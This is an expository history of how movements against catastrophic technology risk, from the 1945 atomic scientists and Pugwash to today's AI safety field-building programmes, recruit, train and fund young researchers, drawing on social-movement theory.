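# How movements against catastrophic technology risk recruit and train young researchers, 1945 to 2026

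## What recruitment and field-building mean

Since 1945, scientists, students and campaigners have several times organised against what they saw as a catastrophic technology risk, the chance that a technology such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or ends civilisation. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb were the first. Later groups took up nuclear arms control, biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Ordinary degrees seldom lead straight to work on such a risk, so each group has had to find newcomers, teach them, and help them make a living from the work.

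### One path into AI safety

Suppose a second-year computer science student at Harvard goes to a meeting of the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group, because a roommate is going. The student knows little about AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. After a few meetings, the student takes an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, in which newcomers read and discuss the subject for several weeks. The next summer, the student joins a research fellowship run by MATS. A research fellowship is a paid or supported position, usually lasting a few months, in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor. A year later, a research institute hires the student. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours names the AI Safety Student Team, BlueDot Impact and MATS as examples in a 2026 career review.

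Recruitment is whatever brought the student to the first meeting and then to the course. Training is what the course and the fellowship provided. A placement is a job or competitive fellowship that a participant obtains after a programme. BlueDot can therefore count the fellowship as a placement. MATS can count the job, and arguably so can BlueDot and the campus group, so several organisations can include the same career in their results.

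Organising means developing people who will recruit others, and it is harder to see from a CV. The student is organising if they stay on to run the campus group, draw in some first-years and teach one of them to lead discussions. Campus groups depend heavily on this work because their leaders graduate. The groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, according to 80,000 Hours, but they fall apart easily without strong organisers.

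A student interested in government might have taken a policy fellowship instead of MATS. These fellowships train people to work in government or at policy institutes, or fund their work there.

All of this is field-building, which means deliberately increasing the number, skill and connections of people working on a problem, rather than working on the problem itself. The argument for it is that an hour spent helping others into the field may yield many hours of their work. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It credits field-building with much of the rise, alongside the surge of interest that large language models set off. 80,000 Hours has a stake in this claim because it is a field-builder itself. It has roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do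 the most good and that was an early source of recruits and money for AI safety.

### A research field, a body of advisers or a mass membership

A movement that wants more people working on a problem can build a research field, whose members publish, win grants and train successors, a body of experts who advise governments, or a mass membership that can march, vote and write to legislators. These aims compete for the same people. A physicist who leaves the laboratory to brief senators is no longer doing research, and a student who spends the term collecting signatures is not training as a researcher or an adviser.

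Sociologists and political scientists have studied recruitment and field-building separately. For research fields, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, start from the idea that changing what a discipline studies is much like running a social movement. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as one whose core members knowingly work together, for a limited period, on a fairly coherent programme of intellectual change. The programme goes against what colleagues in the discipline expect. That makes it political, since success would shift posts, money and attention from some people to others.

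Frickel and Gross add four propositions. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, begins by quoting them. A movement of this kind is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their subject. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs, rare data or equipment, and prestige. Success also depends on local places where members can meet potential recruits repeatedly, and on members framing their ideas to connect with what people in the field already care about.

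The proposition about places bears most directly on recruitment. A laboratory, summer school or weekly student group gives a movement dozens of contacts with the same person and time to answer objections, while a public lecture gives it only one contact. Frickel told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. On this view, an idea must be good to win, but its champions must also build networks and alliances behind it.

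The propositions were a starting point drawn from selected case studies, and Frickel conceded in the same interview that one can learn little from case studies alone about the general conditions under which such movements arise. Frickel and Gross also explain how a movement gains standing among scholars, which is different from reducing a catastrophic risk. A movement could win professorships and journals without changing anything about the missiles or the AI laboratories.

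Influence on governments is the subject of Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas calls the relevant group an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from several disciplines. What they have in common is

- a set of values that gives them a reason to act;
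- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge in their domain;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Experts gain influence when officials face a technical problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate. Officials then need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from each option. Raw data and the usual political guesswork about what other governments intend are little help with this. Officials consult experts who can explain these things, and after a while give them responsibility. Some experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. If experts in several countries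 hold the same views, the governments they advise may converge on the same policy.

In that special issue, Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community did much to create the international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. No leader had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one rested on these experts' causal theories and abstract models. The same lack of experience applies to any catastrophe that has not yet happened. It gives modellers unusual influence and removes the ordinary way of finding out that they are wrong.

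Haas himself sets limits to the theory. One contributor to the issue studied the economists who planned the postwar settlement between Britain and the United States, and found that expert agreement mattered only in areas that were not politically contested. Haas adds that the distribution of power among states still strongly affects how far governments follow their experts. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had applied the idea narrowly, to groups of scientists and in single case studies. Researchers have since applied it to AI safety too. For recruitment, the theory suggests that a few dozen people with the right credentials, shared beliefs and jobs in the right ministry may be enough to influence policy, at least until the issue becomes partisan.

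The political scientist Hahrie Han, who has studied how organisations build a mass membership, distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting many people to act, often just once. In organising, the organisation also invests in people so that they become able and willing to do more and to bring in others. A third type of organisation, which Han calls the "lone wolf", does neither and relies on information such as legal briefs, public comments and research. Many expert groups work this way.

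In *Organizing for Leadership*, a 2021 podcast episode from the Scholars Strategy Network, Han illustrates the difference with two environmental groups that both wanted letters in local newspapers. One wrote a template, so supporters only had to fill in their name and click on a paper. The other paired volunteers from the same community to write a letter together. The template presumably produced more letters per hour of staff time, but the paired volunteers got to know each other, and Han thinks people stay active over the years more because of their commitment to each other than to the issue.

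The evidence comes from a comparison of local chapters within two national organisations, which Han describes in an interview with Good Authority, a politics site. Han chose pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue, in similar communities, with similar members, but where one was much better than the other at getting people involved. The most successful chapters mobilised to reach many people and organised to keep and develop some of them. Chapters that only mobilised reached many people but didn't deepen their involvement, while those that only organised developed their members but reached few people. Han's large-scale example is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which had 2.2 million volunteers in about 10,000 neighbourhood teams, led by 30,000 volunteers who were more committed.

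Han chose the pairs by their results, so success could have produced the better organising, rather than the reverse. Field experiments partly guard against this problem, and Han published a set of them as *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016). In the experiments that Han summarised for Good Authority, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the organisation behaved as a friend might, for instance by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past. Signing a petition is very different from retraining as a virologist or a machine learning researcher, but organisers in this area have taken an interest in Han's work. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Han's distinction to people who run effective altruism groups.

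### Freedom Summer and the pull of personal ties

Han's claim about relationships resembles an older, better-known one. In 1964 civil rights organisations invited college students to spend the summer in Mississippi, registering black voters and drawing attention to the denial of their rights. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the project's workers that June. Many of the students the project had accepted never went.

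In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the project applications of 720 people who went with those of the 241 who withdrew, about a quarter of the total. The applicants had filled in the forms before the summer, so their experience in Mississippi could not affect their answers. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. The two groups differed little in strength of belief. In a passage from his 1988 book on the project, which Milan (2017) quotes in *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows, and that their close ties to the project left them better placed to act on their commitment.

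This comparison supports only limited conclusions. Everyone in it had applied to spend a summer in danger, so commitment was high throughout and had little room to vary. Statisticians call this range restriction, meaning that a correlation weakens when it is measured only among people already selected for high scores. Conviction may have mattered a great deal to who applied. McAdam's model allows for that, because it holds that identifying with the movement's values disposes a person to take part, and past activism and supportive networks then pull the person into going. Friendships were also not assigned at random, and students with many ties to the project may have differed from the others in ways that the application forms did not record.

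Still, the design is better than most. In a later chapter, *Beyond Structural Analysis* (2001), McAdam complains that researchers on recruitment overwhelmingly survey activists after they have joined. Such surveys reliably find that activists knew other activists, but they miss people who also knew an activist and didn't join, perhaps because someone else talked them out of it. The same weakness affects a figure that 80,000 Hours cites for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work in the area, surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. The survey missed people who took the same courses and then chose another career.

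McAdam's chapter, following a 1993 article with Ronnelle Paulsen, also describes how a social tie might draw someone into a movement. Someone has to try to recruit the person. The attempt has to connect the movement with an identity the person already values, such as being a Christian or a good scientist. People who sustain that identity have to approve, and others who matter to the person must not object too strongly. A close friend can do several of these things at once, which is why friends recruit so well. For a doctoral student, the decisive objection might come from a supervisor. This is an extrapolation, because McAdam built the 1986 model for high-risk activism, and young researchers usually risk their careers rather than their lives.

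People can even join a movement for its social ties before they share its beliefs. In the Scholars Strategy Network episode, Han describes the sociologist Ziad Munson's study of front-line activists in the American anti-abortion movement. Munson found that about 47% had supported abortion rights or had no view when they first joined. These recruits had come for company, often after moving to a new town, and adopted the movement's convictions later. This is awkward for a movement that depends on sound technical judgement, because friendships can spread mistaken beliefs as well as true ones.

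Freedom Summer also changed those who went. McAdam's follow-up found them significantly more civic-minded and more committed to activism later on than the accepted students who had stayed away. McAdam then studied Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in American schools. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* reports a talk on how the two studies' results contrasted. An intense shared placement does not always turn people into lifelong activists.

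### Four questions for every case

The atomic scientists of 1945 and the AI student groups of 2026 differ in almost every way, including how much evidence they left, but the same four questions apply to both.

1. Who was recruited, and how? Personal invitation, a course advertisement and a shocking piece of news reach different people, and the records often show only those who stayed.
2. What were they taught? The content may be technical skill, a shared account of the danger, or the craft of lobbying and running meetings.
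3. Who organised the work and who paid for it? A volunteer committee, a university, a foundation and a government each have their own reasons to stop.
4. What resulted? Attendance and placements are the easiest results to count. Changes in research or policy matter more, and so does the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with a programme and what would have happened without it.

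## The atomic scientists' movement, 1945 to 1947

By the summer of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, had gathered thousands of scientists and engineers at a few guarded sites. These sites included the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. Less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, people from all the main sites had set up a national federation to lobby Congress. In an article for the American Physical Society, the science writer Garisto quotes the historian Donald Strickland, who called it "perhaps the only sustained organized political activity by scientists as such" in world history.

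### Associations at the bomb laboratories

Some of these scientists had objected to government policy during the war. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and colleagues at Chicago warned the War Department that using the bomb without notice would set off an arms race. The next month, project scientists petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender first. Neither appeal changed the decision to use the bomb, and secrecy kept both from the public. The standard history of what followed is Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). Drueding's thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), draws heavily on Smith but is more critical. It argues that ordinary laboratory staff were driven into politics by the failure of these early efforts and by the public silence of the famous physicists who advised the government.

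Staff at Los Alamos founded their association on 30 August, according to SNAC's archive record *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*. They declared that "by virtue of their special knowledge" they had political responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. *The Atomic Genie* (2011), a post on the trivia blog Futility Closet, puts the number of founders at about 500, but this figure needs caution. The Chicago association followed on 26 September. It was open to anyone who had been a scientific employee of the Manhattan Project and to no one else, according to the catalogue entry for AIP's *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955 (bulk 1945-1949)*. At Oak Ridge, the laboratory scientists, production scientists and engineers started separate groups, which did not fully merge until June 1946, according to the UC San Diego Library.

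Recruitment was fast because the Army had already put the people who understood the bomb in the same buildings and connected those buildings to one another. An organiser at Chicago could find members down the corridor who already knew about the bomb and were often worried about it. Few movements can have had better local meeting places of the kind that Frickel and Gross describe. Many of the staff also shared a resentment of the military secrecy they had worked under for years.

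### The May-Johnson bill

For two months the associations kept quiet in public because the War Department had asked them to. They agreed that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb and that only international control could prevent an arms race, but they had no definite plan of action.

On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a War Department bill to control atomic energy within the United States. It proposed a part-time commission headed by a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could hold both posts. The commission would have custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and power over any research involving nuclear fission, on any scale. Accounts differ on the penalties for breaking its secrecy rules, but Drueding gives up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, with heavier penalties for anyone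 who meant to harm the country.

The scientists disliked the secrecy, and they disliked the bill's tone even more. One Oak Ridge physicist said that a foreign scientist reading the bill would conclude that the Americans were preparing to bomb other countries. Leo Szilard brought copies to Chicago on about 9 October, and the association there met the same evening. Within days, scientists in Chicago were sending telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge were telephoning New York. The House Military Affairs Committee, meanwhile, had completed its hearings in one day. General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, was among those who testified in favour.

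Scientists at Los Alamos hesitated to oppose the Johnson Bill. "We are discussing the Johnson Bill for all we are worth," William Higinbotham, who chaired the association there, wrote to Chicago on 16 October, adding that there was no unanimity yet. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had endorsed the bill along with Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, and was telling the staff that public opposition would do harm. Drueding traces the difference between the sites to the war years, when managers at Chicago and Oak Ridge kept each group of scientists ignorant of what the others were doing, while Oppenheimer insisted that cleared staff at Los Alamos could talk freely with one another, and earned their trust. The ties that sped up recruitment could therefore also slow it. At Los Alamos, the kind of objection that can block a recruit in McAdam's model came from the director. This delayed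 the movement by a couple of weeks, but by the end of October all four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington.

### The federation and its members

Delegates from the laboratories met in Washington on 31 October and formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. FAS (1995) gives that founding date, while FAS's *Our History* gives November. Scientists who had never worked on the bomb also wanted to join, and a partner organisation was open to all scientists and engineers. In January 1946 the two organisations merged as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). SNAC's archive record *Federation of American Scientists* (2016) describes it as a federation of seven associations.

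More groups kept joining. The Association of Cambridge Scientists drew mainly on the staffs of Harvard and MIT, according to AIP's *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946*. A Washington association formed in January 1946, and New York, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh had their own. FAS's *The Legacy of the Federation of American Scientists* says these groups sprang up spontaneously at universities and research facilities, and that headquarters then coordinated their work.

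The members were young working scientists rather than students. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older, and most were around thirty. The members had salaries, technical reputations and the prestige of having worked on the atomic bomb. Higinbotham, who became the federation's first chairman, had held a mid-level post at Los Alamos. He led the electronics group in one of its divisions, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Willy Higinbotham*. Some eminent scientists took part, among them Franck, Szilard and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, but Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who already advised the government, stayed out.

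Membership figures are patchy. In January 1946 a federation witness told the Senate that "more than fifteen hundred Manhattan Project scientists and engineers" supported civilian control, along with thousands of other scientists. That was a lobbyist's count of supporters, who were not necessarily dues-paying members. Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, citing Smith's history, puts the "scientists' movement" at roughly 3,000 people, a minority of American scientists. FAS says it had grown to nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

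These last two figures count different things. Smith's 3,000 covers a loose movement between 1945 and 1947, and could include people who worked with a local group or an allied committee but never joined the federation. The 2,500 is one organisation's membership at a later date. Both figures can be right, and the gap doesn't show that 500 people left. Briggle also reports that about 90% of Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's mission, which suggests that winning scientists' agreement was much easier than recruiting them as members.

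### Learning politics on the job

Nobody trained these scientists for politics. They took turns travelling to Washington, where the federation had a small office and one secretary, and met senators three times a week. Those who stayed behind followed events through newsletters, including a weekly from the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. Its first issue, *The Los Alamos News Letter, October 25, 1945* (1945), set out the association's committees and membership.

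The movement's scientists mainly offered lawmakers their knowledge of physics. In November and December 1945, a new Senate committee on atomic energy, led by Brien McMahon of Connecticut, spent much of its time learning how atomic energy worked. The physicist Edward Condon advised the committee, and scientists from the movement were its main early witnesses. They hoped that senators who understood fission would write sensible laws about it. Many officials replied that scientists were not competent to discuss policy, an objection the scientists faced for years.

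Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, is a good example of how the scientists learned. In March 1946 Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to find out about everything before the new atomic commission. Hogness went to Washington to "see what he could do", kept in close touch with McMahon and Condon, and got a meeting with General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limiting the military's power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment so that the board dealt only with military applications and the commission only had to keep it "fully informed". No movement group formally approved the deal, and some members thought Hogness could have got more if he had asked.

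Four scientists at Oak Ridge tried to work out a political position by writing to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mainly American and British. They asked whether there should be a world government and how soon. More than 100 replied, and the four compiled a report in 1947, according to the online magazine Inkstick.

Most of the movement's effort went into reaching the public. The Chicago association began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, with Eugene Rabinowitch as editor, for both scientists and lay readers. It had a circulation of about 16,000 by the end of its first year. The federation's book of essays, *One World or None*, came out in March 1946 at a dollar a copy and sold nearly 100,000. Members gave talks and radio interviews across the country. Because most of them were young and unknown, the magazine articles placed by their hired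 publicist, Michael Amrine, appeared under the names of prominent scientists.

Civic groups helped the movement reach more people than the scientists could have reached alone. In November 1945 the federation and eleven civilian organisations set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent speakers and newsletters to churches, unions and the League of Women Voters. Its leaflet *Education for Survival*, which sold 30,000 copies by June 1946, taught that there could be no secret and no defence, and that there must be world control. It also explained how to run a community forum. At one summer conference, 300 young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate hearings. In Han's terms much of this was mobilising, since the usual request was a letter to Congress, but the forums required more of participants.

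The movement had almost no plan for recruiting more scientists. Drueding notes that it aimed nearly all its work at the general public and seemed uninterested in recruiting within the profession, even though it grew quickly in its first year through existing contacts. Students heard speakers at events such as a conference at Reed College, but nobody was preparing them to take over.

### Who paid

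The federation got its money from dues, book sales and fund-raising dinners in New York. It spent only $23,368 between January and August 1946, and by September it was $10,000 in debt.

Albert Einstein's signature on an appeal could bring in much more money. In the spring of 1946 Daniel Melcher, who directed the National Committee on Atomic Information, and Harold Oram, a professional fundraiser who thought the cause could raise $20,000 a month, went to see Einstein at Princeton. The meeting led to the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, with Einstein as chair and Condon, Szilard, Urey and the physicist Hans Bethe as the other first members. Its first appeal, sent by telegram in late May, raised nearly $100,000, more than four times what the federation had spent in eight months. The fundraising also spread through personal ties, as donors sent in lists of their friends, and in 1948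 Oram counted at least 15,000 supporters.

But the Emergency Committee was tax-exempt, so it could not pay for lobbying. Its money went to the *Bulletin* and to the National Committee on Atomic Information while the federation struggled with its debt. The tax rules still allowed the federation to lobby, but they made education much easier to fund. Some leaders wanted the federation to seek tax-exempt status as well. The local associations refused, because it would have had to stop lobbying for particular bills and present both sides of every question. Instead, in December 1946, the leaders created the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education with $13,600 from the Emergency Committee. It too was short of money throughout its life, according to AIP's *Association of Scientists for Atomic Education records, 1946-1948*.

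### How far the scientists caused civilian control

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five full-time members, control over the production of fissionable material and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says it was "instrumental" in passing the law, which is more accurate for some stages of the campaign for it than for others.

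The evidence that the scientists influenced legislation is strongest for the autumn of 1945. The sponsors of the War Department's atomic energy bill wanted it passed quickly, and a single day of hearings would have suited them. Condon, Szilard and Urey protested, and the House committee held a second day on 18 October, at which Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified against the bill. The following week the committee narrowed the proposed commission's powers and softened the secrecy rules. Truman's support was fading by November, and the Senate did not take up the bill in December. Without the protest, Congress might well have passed something close to the War Department's draft before most people had heard of it.

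The bill faced obstacles besides the scientists. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the War Department surprised many in Washington by sending it to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other departments. John Snyder, one of Truman's officials, wrote a critical analysis of the bill. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the General Federation of Women's Clubs backed civilian control. Scientists were also divided. About 200 people from Caltech and neighbouring institutions, including Oppenheimer, signed a letter supporting the bill.

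The scientists also had a clear influence on the replacement bill, which McMahon introduced on 20 December. A young assistant to the Senate committee's counsel drafted it, and Drueding believes the Chicago association influenced the draft. The bill met all the movement's main objections, and any later international agreement would override it. But McMahon also had his own reasons to take up the cause. Garisto describes him as an ambitious young senator, and atomic energy was the biggest new subject in Washington.

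The scientists' influence weakened from February 1946. On the 16th, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Letters to Congress supporting McMahon's bill dwindled almost immediately, which suggests that months of public education had not produced firm support. After that, civilian control depended a good deal on officials who would have been in office even without the scientists' movement. Truman had endorsed a civilian commission in January, the Secretary of War had accepted one without much enthusiasm, and Eisenhower helped to limit the Vandenberg amendment.

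Congress demanded stricter secrecy in return. It changed a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control", which made atomic information secret unless the commission released it. In July the House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. While negotiators from the two chambers worked out a single text, movement scientists bombarded them with telegrams, calls and visits. The negotiators dropped the military seats that the House had wanted on the commission, but kept wide powers for the FBI and a death penalty for deliberate leaks. Some of the negotiations had little to do with scientists. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, describes a 90-minute speech by Senator Eugene Millikin in defence of the Senate's patent rules, which stayed in the bill.

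The Act also gave civilians less control than the campaign had hoped. It made all development of atomic energy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security" and let the President order the commission to hand over weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the commission kept nearly the whole stockpile under Truman, but that the military took custody of almost every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. The May-Johnson bill was also less military than its opponents claimed. It allowed officers to run the commission but did not require it, so Truman could have appointed civilians under either measure.

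The scientists probably deserve most of the credit for stopping the first bill, a large share for the text of the second, and little for its survival after February. Historians who disagree about much else accept that the scientists had real influence. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) is a much darker book than Smith's, but according to the Physics World review *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, it also treats the creation of the civilian commission as the high point of significant political power for the scientists' organisations.

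### Why international control failed

Most members cared more about the other goal, a world authority that could prevent an arms race, because a civilian commission in Washington would not prevent one.

For a few weeks in 1946, the atomic scientists seemed likely to get international control of atomic energy. A State Department advisory board, chaired by David Lilienthal and with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run everything from uranium mines to power plants. The board also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding contaminants to make it unusable in bombs. Many scientists doubted that this would work, and a later committee that included Oppenheimer warned against counting on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that nobody had plants to reverse it. The movement still took up the plan. "We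 clasped the new bible in our hands," Higinbotham recalled, and members went out to ring doorbells.

Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, then chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Higinbotham wrote in his journal that he felt "quite sick" at the news. Baruch made the plan harder for Moscow to accept, above all by insisting that no country could use its Security Council veto to block enforcement. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. He proposed instead that countries promise not to make or use nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, which would then have disarmed only the United States. By late June, nine of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission supported Baruch, the Soviet Union and Poland opposed him, and the Netherlands was undecided. On 1 July the United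 States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini.

In September a committee of scientists from the countries involved, including the Soviet Union, agreed unanimously that no technical barrier prevented effective control. They left open whether control was politically possible. Negotiations then stalled, the movement had nearly given up by March 1947, and the UN commission formally declared a deadlock in the spring of 1948.

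This result counts against the movement's theory of how to change policy. Its members believed that reasonable people who knew the facts about atomic energy would agree with them. The technical committee established the facts, but its governments still disagreed because each was concerned with what the other would do with the bomb. An education campaign aimed at American voters also could not put pressure on Stalin. The scientists had made no public comment on Baruch's appointment and had left the manoeuvring to Oppenheimer. A softer American plan might have prolonged the talks, but even a much larger movement would probably have failed. American-Soviet relations had been getting worse since February, and it is hard to imagine Stalin's government handing over its uranium mines to an international body.

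### Why the membership did not hold

The decline began in the autumn of 1946, within weeks of the Act. While fighting the May-Johnson bill, the associations had an opponent, a deadline and an obvious thing to ask of each member, but international control left them waiting for months and then years while diplomats talked. With no bill to fight, members also began to disagree about what they wanted. Some pushed for full world government and others for patience with the UN. Urey came to favour an alliance of countries willing to pool sovereignty against totalitarianism, while Edward Teller, who was outside the movement, argued that scientists should keep the country ready for war.

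These disagreements made fundraising harder. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members signed a statement that asked for little beyond more education and continued faith in the UN. Oram told the committee that he could not raise money without a clear position to present to donors, and it stopped appealing for funds that June. The education bodies that had depended on it soon collapsed, and the committee dissolved in September 1951, according to SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*.

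Smith attributes the loss of momentum mainly to hopelessness about the UN, a sense that the Cold War world was tolerable after all, and the government's growing use of scientists as advisers, which let them influence policy from inside. Smith was close to the people in the story and had worked on the staff of the *Bulletin*, according to the author note to Smith's *The First to Oppose*. Wang, who used declassified FBI files, gives much more weight to anticommunism and to the loyalty investigations that could lead to a politically active scientist losing a job. Smith's account fits the start of the decline better, since the federation was already in debt by September 1946 and the worst clearance cases came from 1947 onwards, but Wang's account better explains why so few people came back.

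The way the movement had recruited probably mattered too. It had grown through wartime workplaces, which were breaking up as staff returned to universities and industry. The federation needed another way to find members and train leaders, but it had put its effort into reaching voters instead. Some chapters carried on. The University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the Washington Association of Scientists Records 1946-1957* (2007) shows the Washington group still active in 1957, after many of its sister organisations had gone.

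## Smaller networks and the test-ban campaign, 1947 to 1968

A physicist who joined the atomic scientists' federation in 1945 spent little more than spare time and train fares on it, but a few years later joining could end a career.

### Loyalty investigations

*Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes what politically active scientists risked. Those on classified projects could lose their security clearance, and with it their research. All federal employees had to pass a loyalty check or leave. By the early 1950s many universities were firing and blacklisting staff who refused to cooperate with congressional or state investigators. Scientists who openly dissented could also lose grants or permission to travel. According to the Nuclear Museum, roughly 10% of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearance by 1950.

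The arms race also made activism riskier for physicists. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Physics had become a well-funded profession with government contracts and advisory posts, so physicists had more to lose than before the war.

The House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) began investigating the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge in June 1946, as the House took up the atomic energy bill. HUAC's best-known scientific target was Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee and now directed the National Bureau of Standards. In a report on 1 March 1948, HUAC called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It accused him of nothing unlawful, but cited his acquaintances and his membership of a society that exchanged openly available science with the Soviet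 Union. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him six days earlier.

The federation urged its members to write to Congress, the main scientific societies issued statements, and some 150 scientists, nine of them Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in Condon's honour. The House still went on to vote HUAC a record budget. Few scientists could have drawn on such prominent support. A junior chemist waiting for a clearance had much less protection and would have been sensible not to get involved.

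The FBI and the Navy both watched the federation itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes files full of reports from people who had attended federation meetings. The Navy sent one of its own scientists, apparently reluctant, to join the San Francisco chapter and report back. The FBI's investigation did not find that communists dominated the federation or that its policies were pro-communist. Even so, Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the Attorney General had considered listing it as subversive, because its newsletter seemed to oppose the government on several points of atomic policy.

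Much of the federation's effort now went into protecting scientists. It surveyed them about clearance problems and in autumn 1948 set up a committee on loyalty cases. *Loyalty and Security* (Physics Today, 1953) reported that a successor committee in New Haven was keeping a file of current regulations and giving informal advice. According to Physics World's summary of Wang's account, scientists' organisations gave up public campaigning for closed-door negotiation over limited goals. This seemed to soften the purge at first, but in the long run they lost their influence as a result. Prominence did not protect Oppenheimer either. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission told him that it was suspending his clearance over 24 allegations, as AIP records, and he never got it back.

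Historians can't easily tell how many scientists the investigations kept out, because those who decided not to join left no application forms. McAdam complained of the same problem in studies of activists. The federation still had about thirty chapters in the 1950s but only two by 1970, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*. Many chapters therefore lasted into the years of the investigations, at least on paper, so fear alone probably doesn't explain why they disappeared. Fear does help explain why the next international effort by scientists was small, private and full of people with secure reputations.

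### Pugwash and recruitment by invitation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had worked at Los Alamos, analysed the fallout and concluded that the bomb was far dirtier than officials had admitted. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a warning to governments and got Einstein to sign it days before Einstein died. Eleven people signed the warning, issued in July 1955 as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Their average age was 62 (Rotblat 1998, *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*).

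Twenty-two scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. About 70% were physicists, and Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, thought it mattered that they already knew and trusted one another's research. Russell, who had signed the invitations, worried about political balance. Eric Burhop, a left-wing British physicist who had helped prepare the meeting, attended as staff to keep his name off the list of participants.

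According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), nobody could apply to join; a small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation from someone already involved. Anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite", but one invitation did not guarantee another. About 430 scientists had attended at least once by 1967, far fewer than the 2,500 members the federation had in 1948. Communist governments chose their own participants for political reliability, and briefed and debriefed them.

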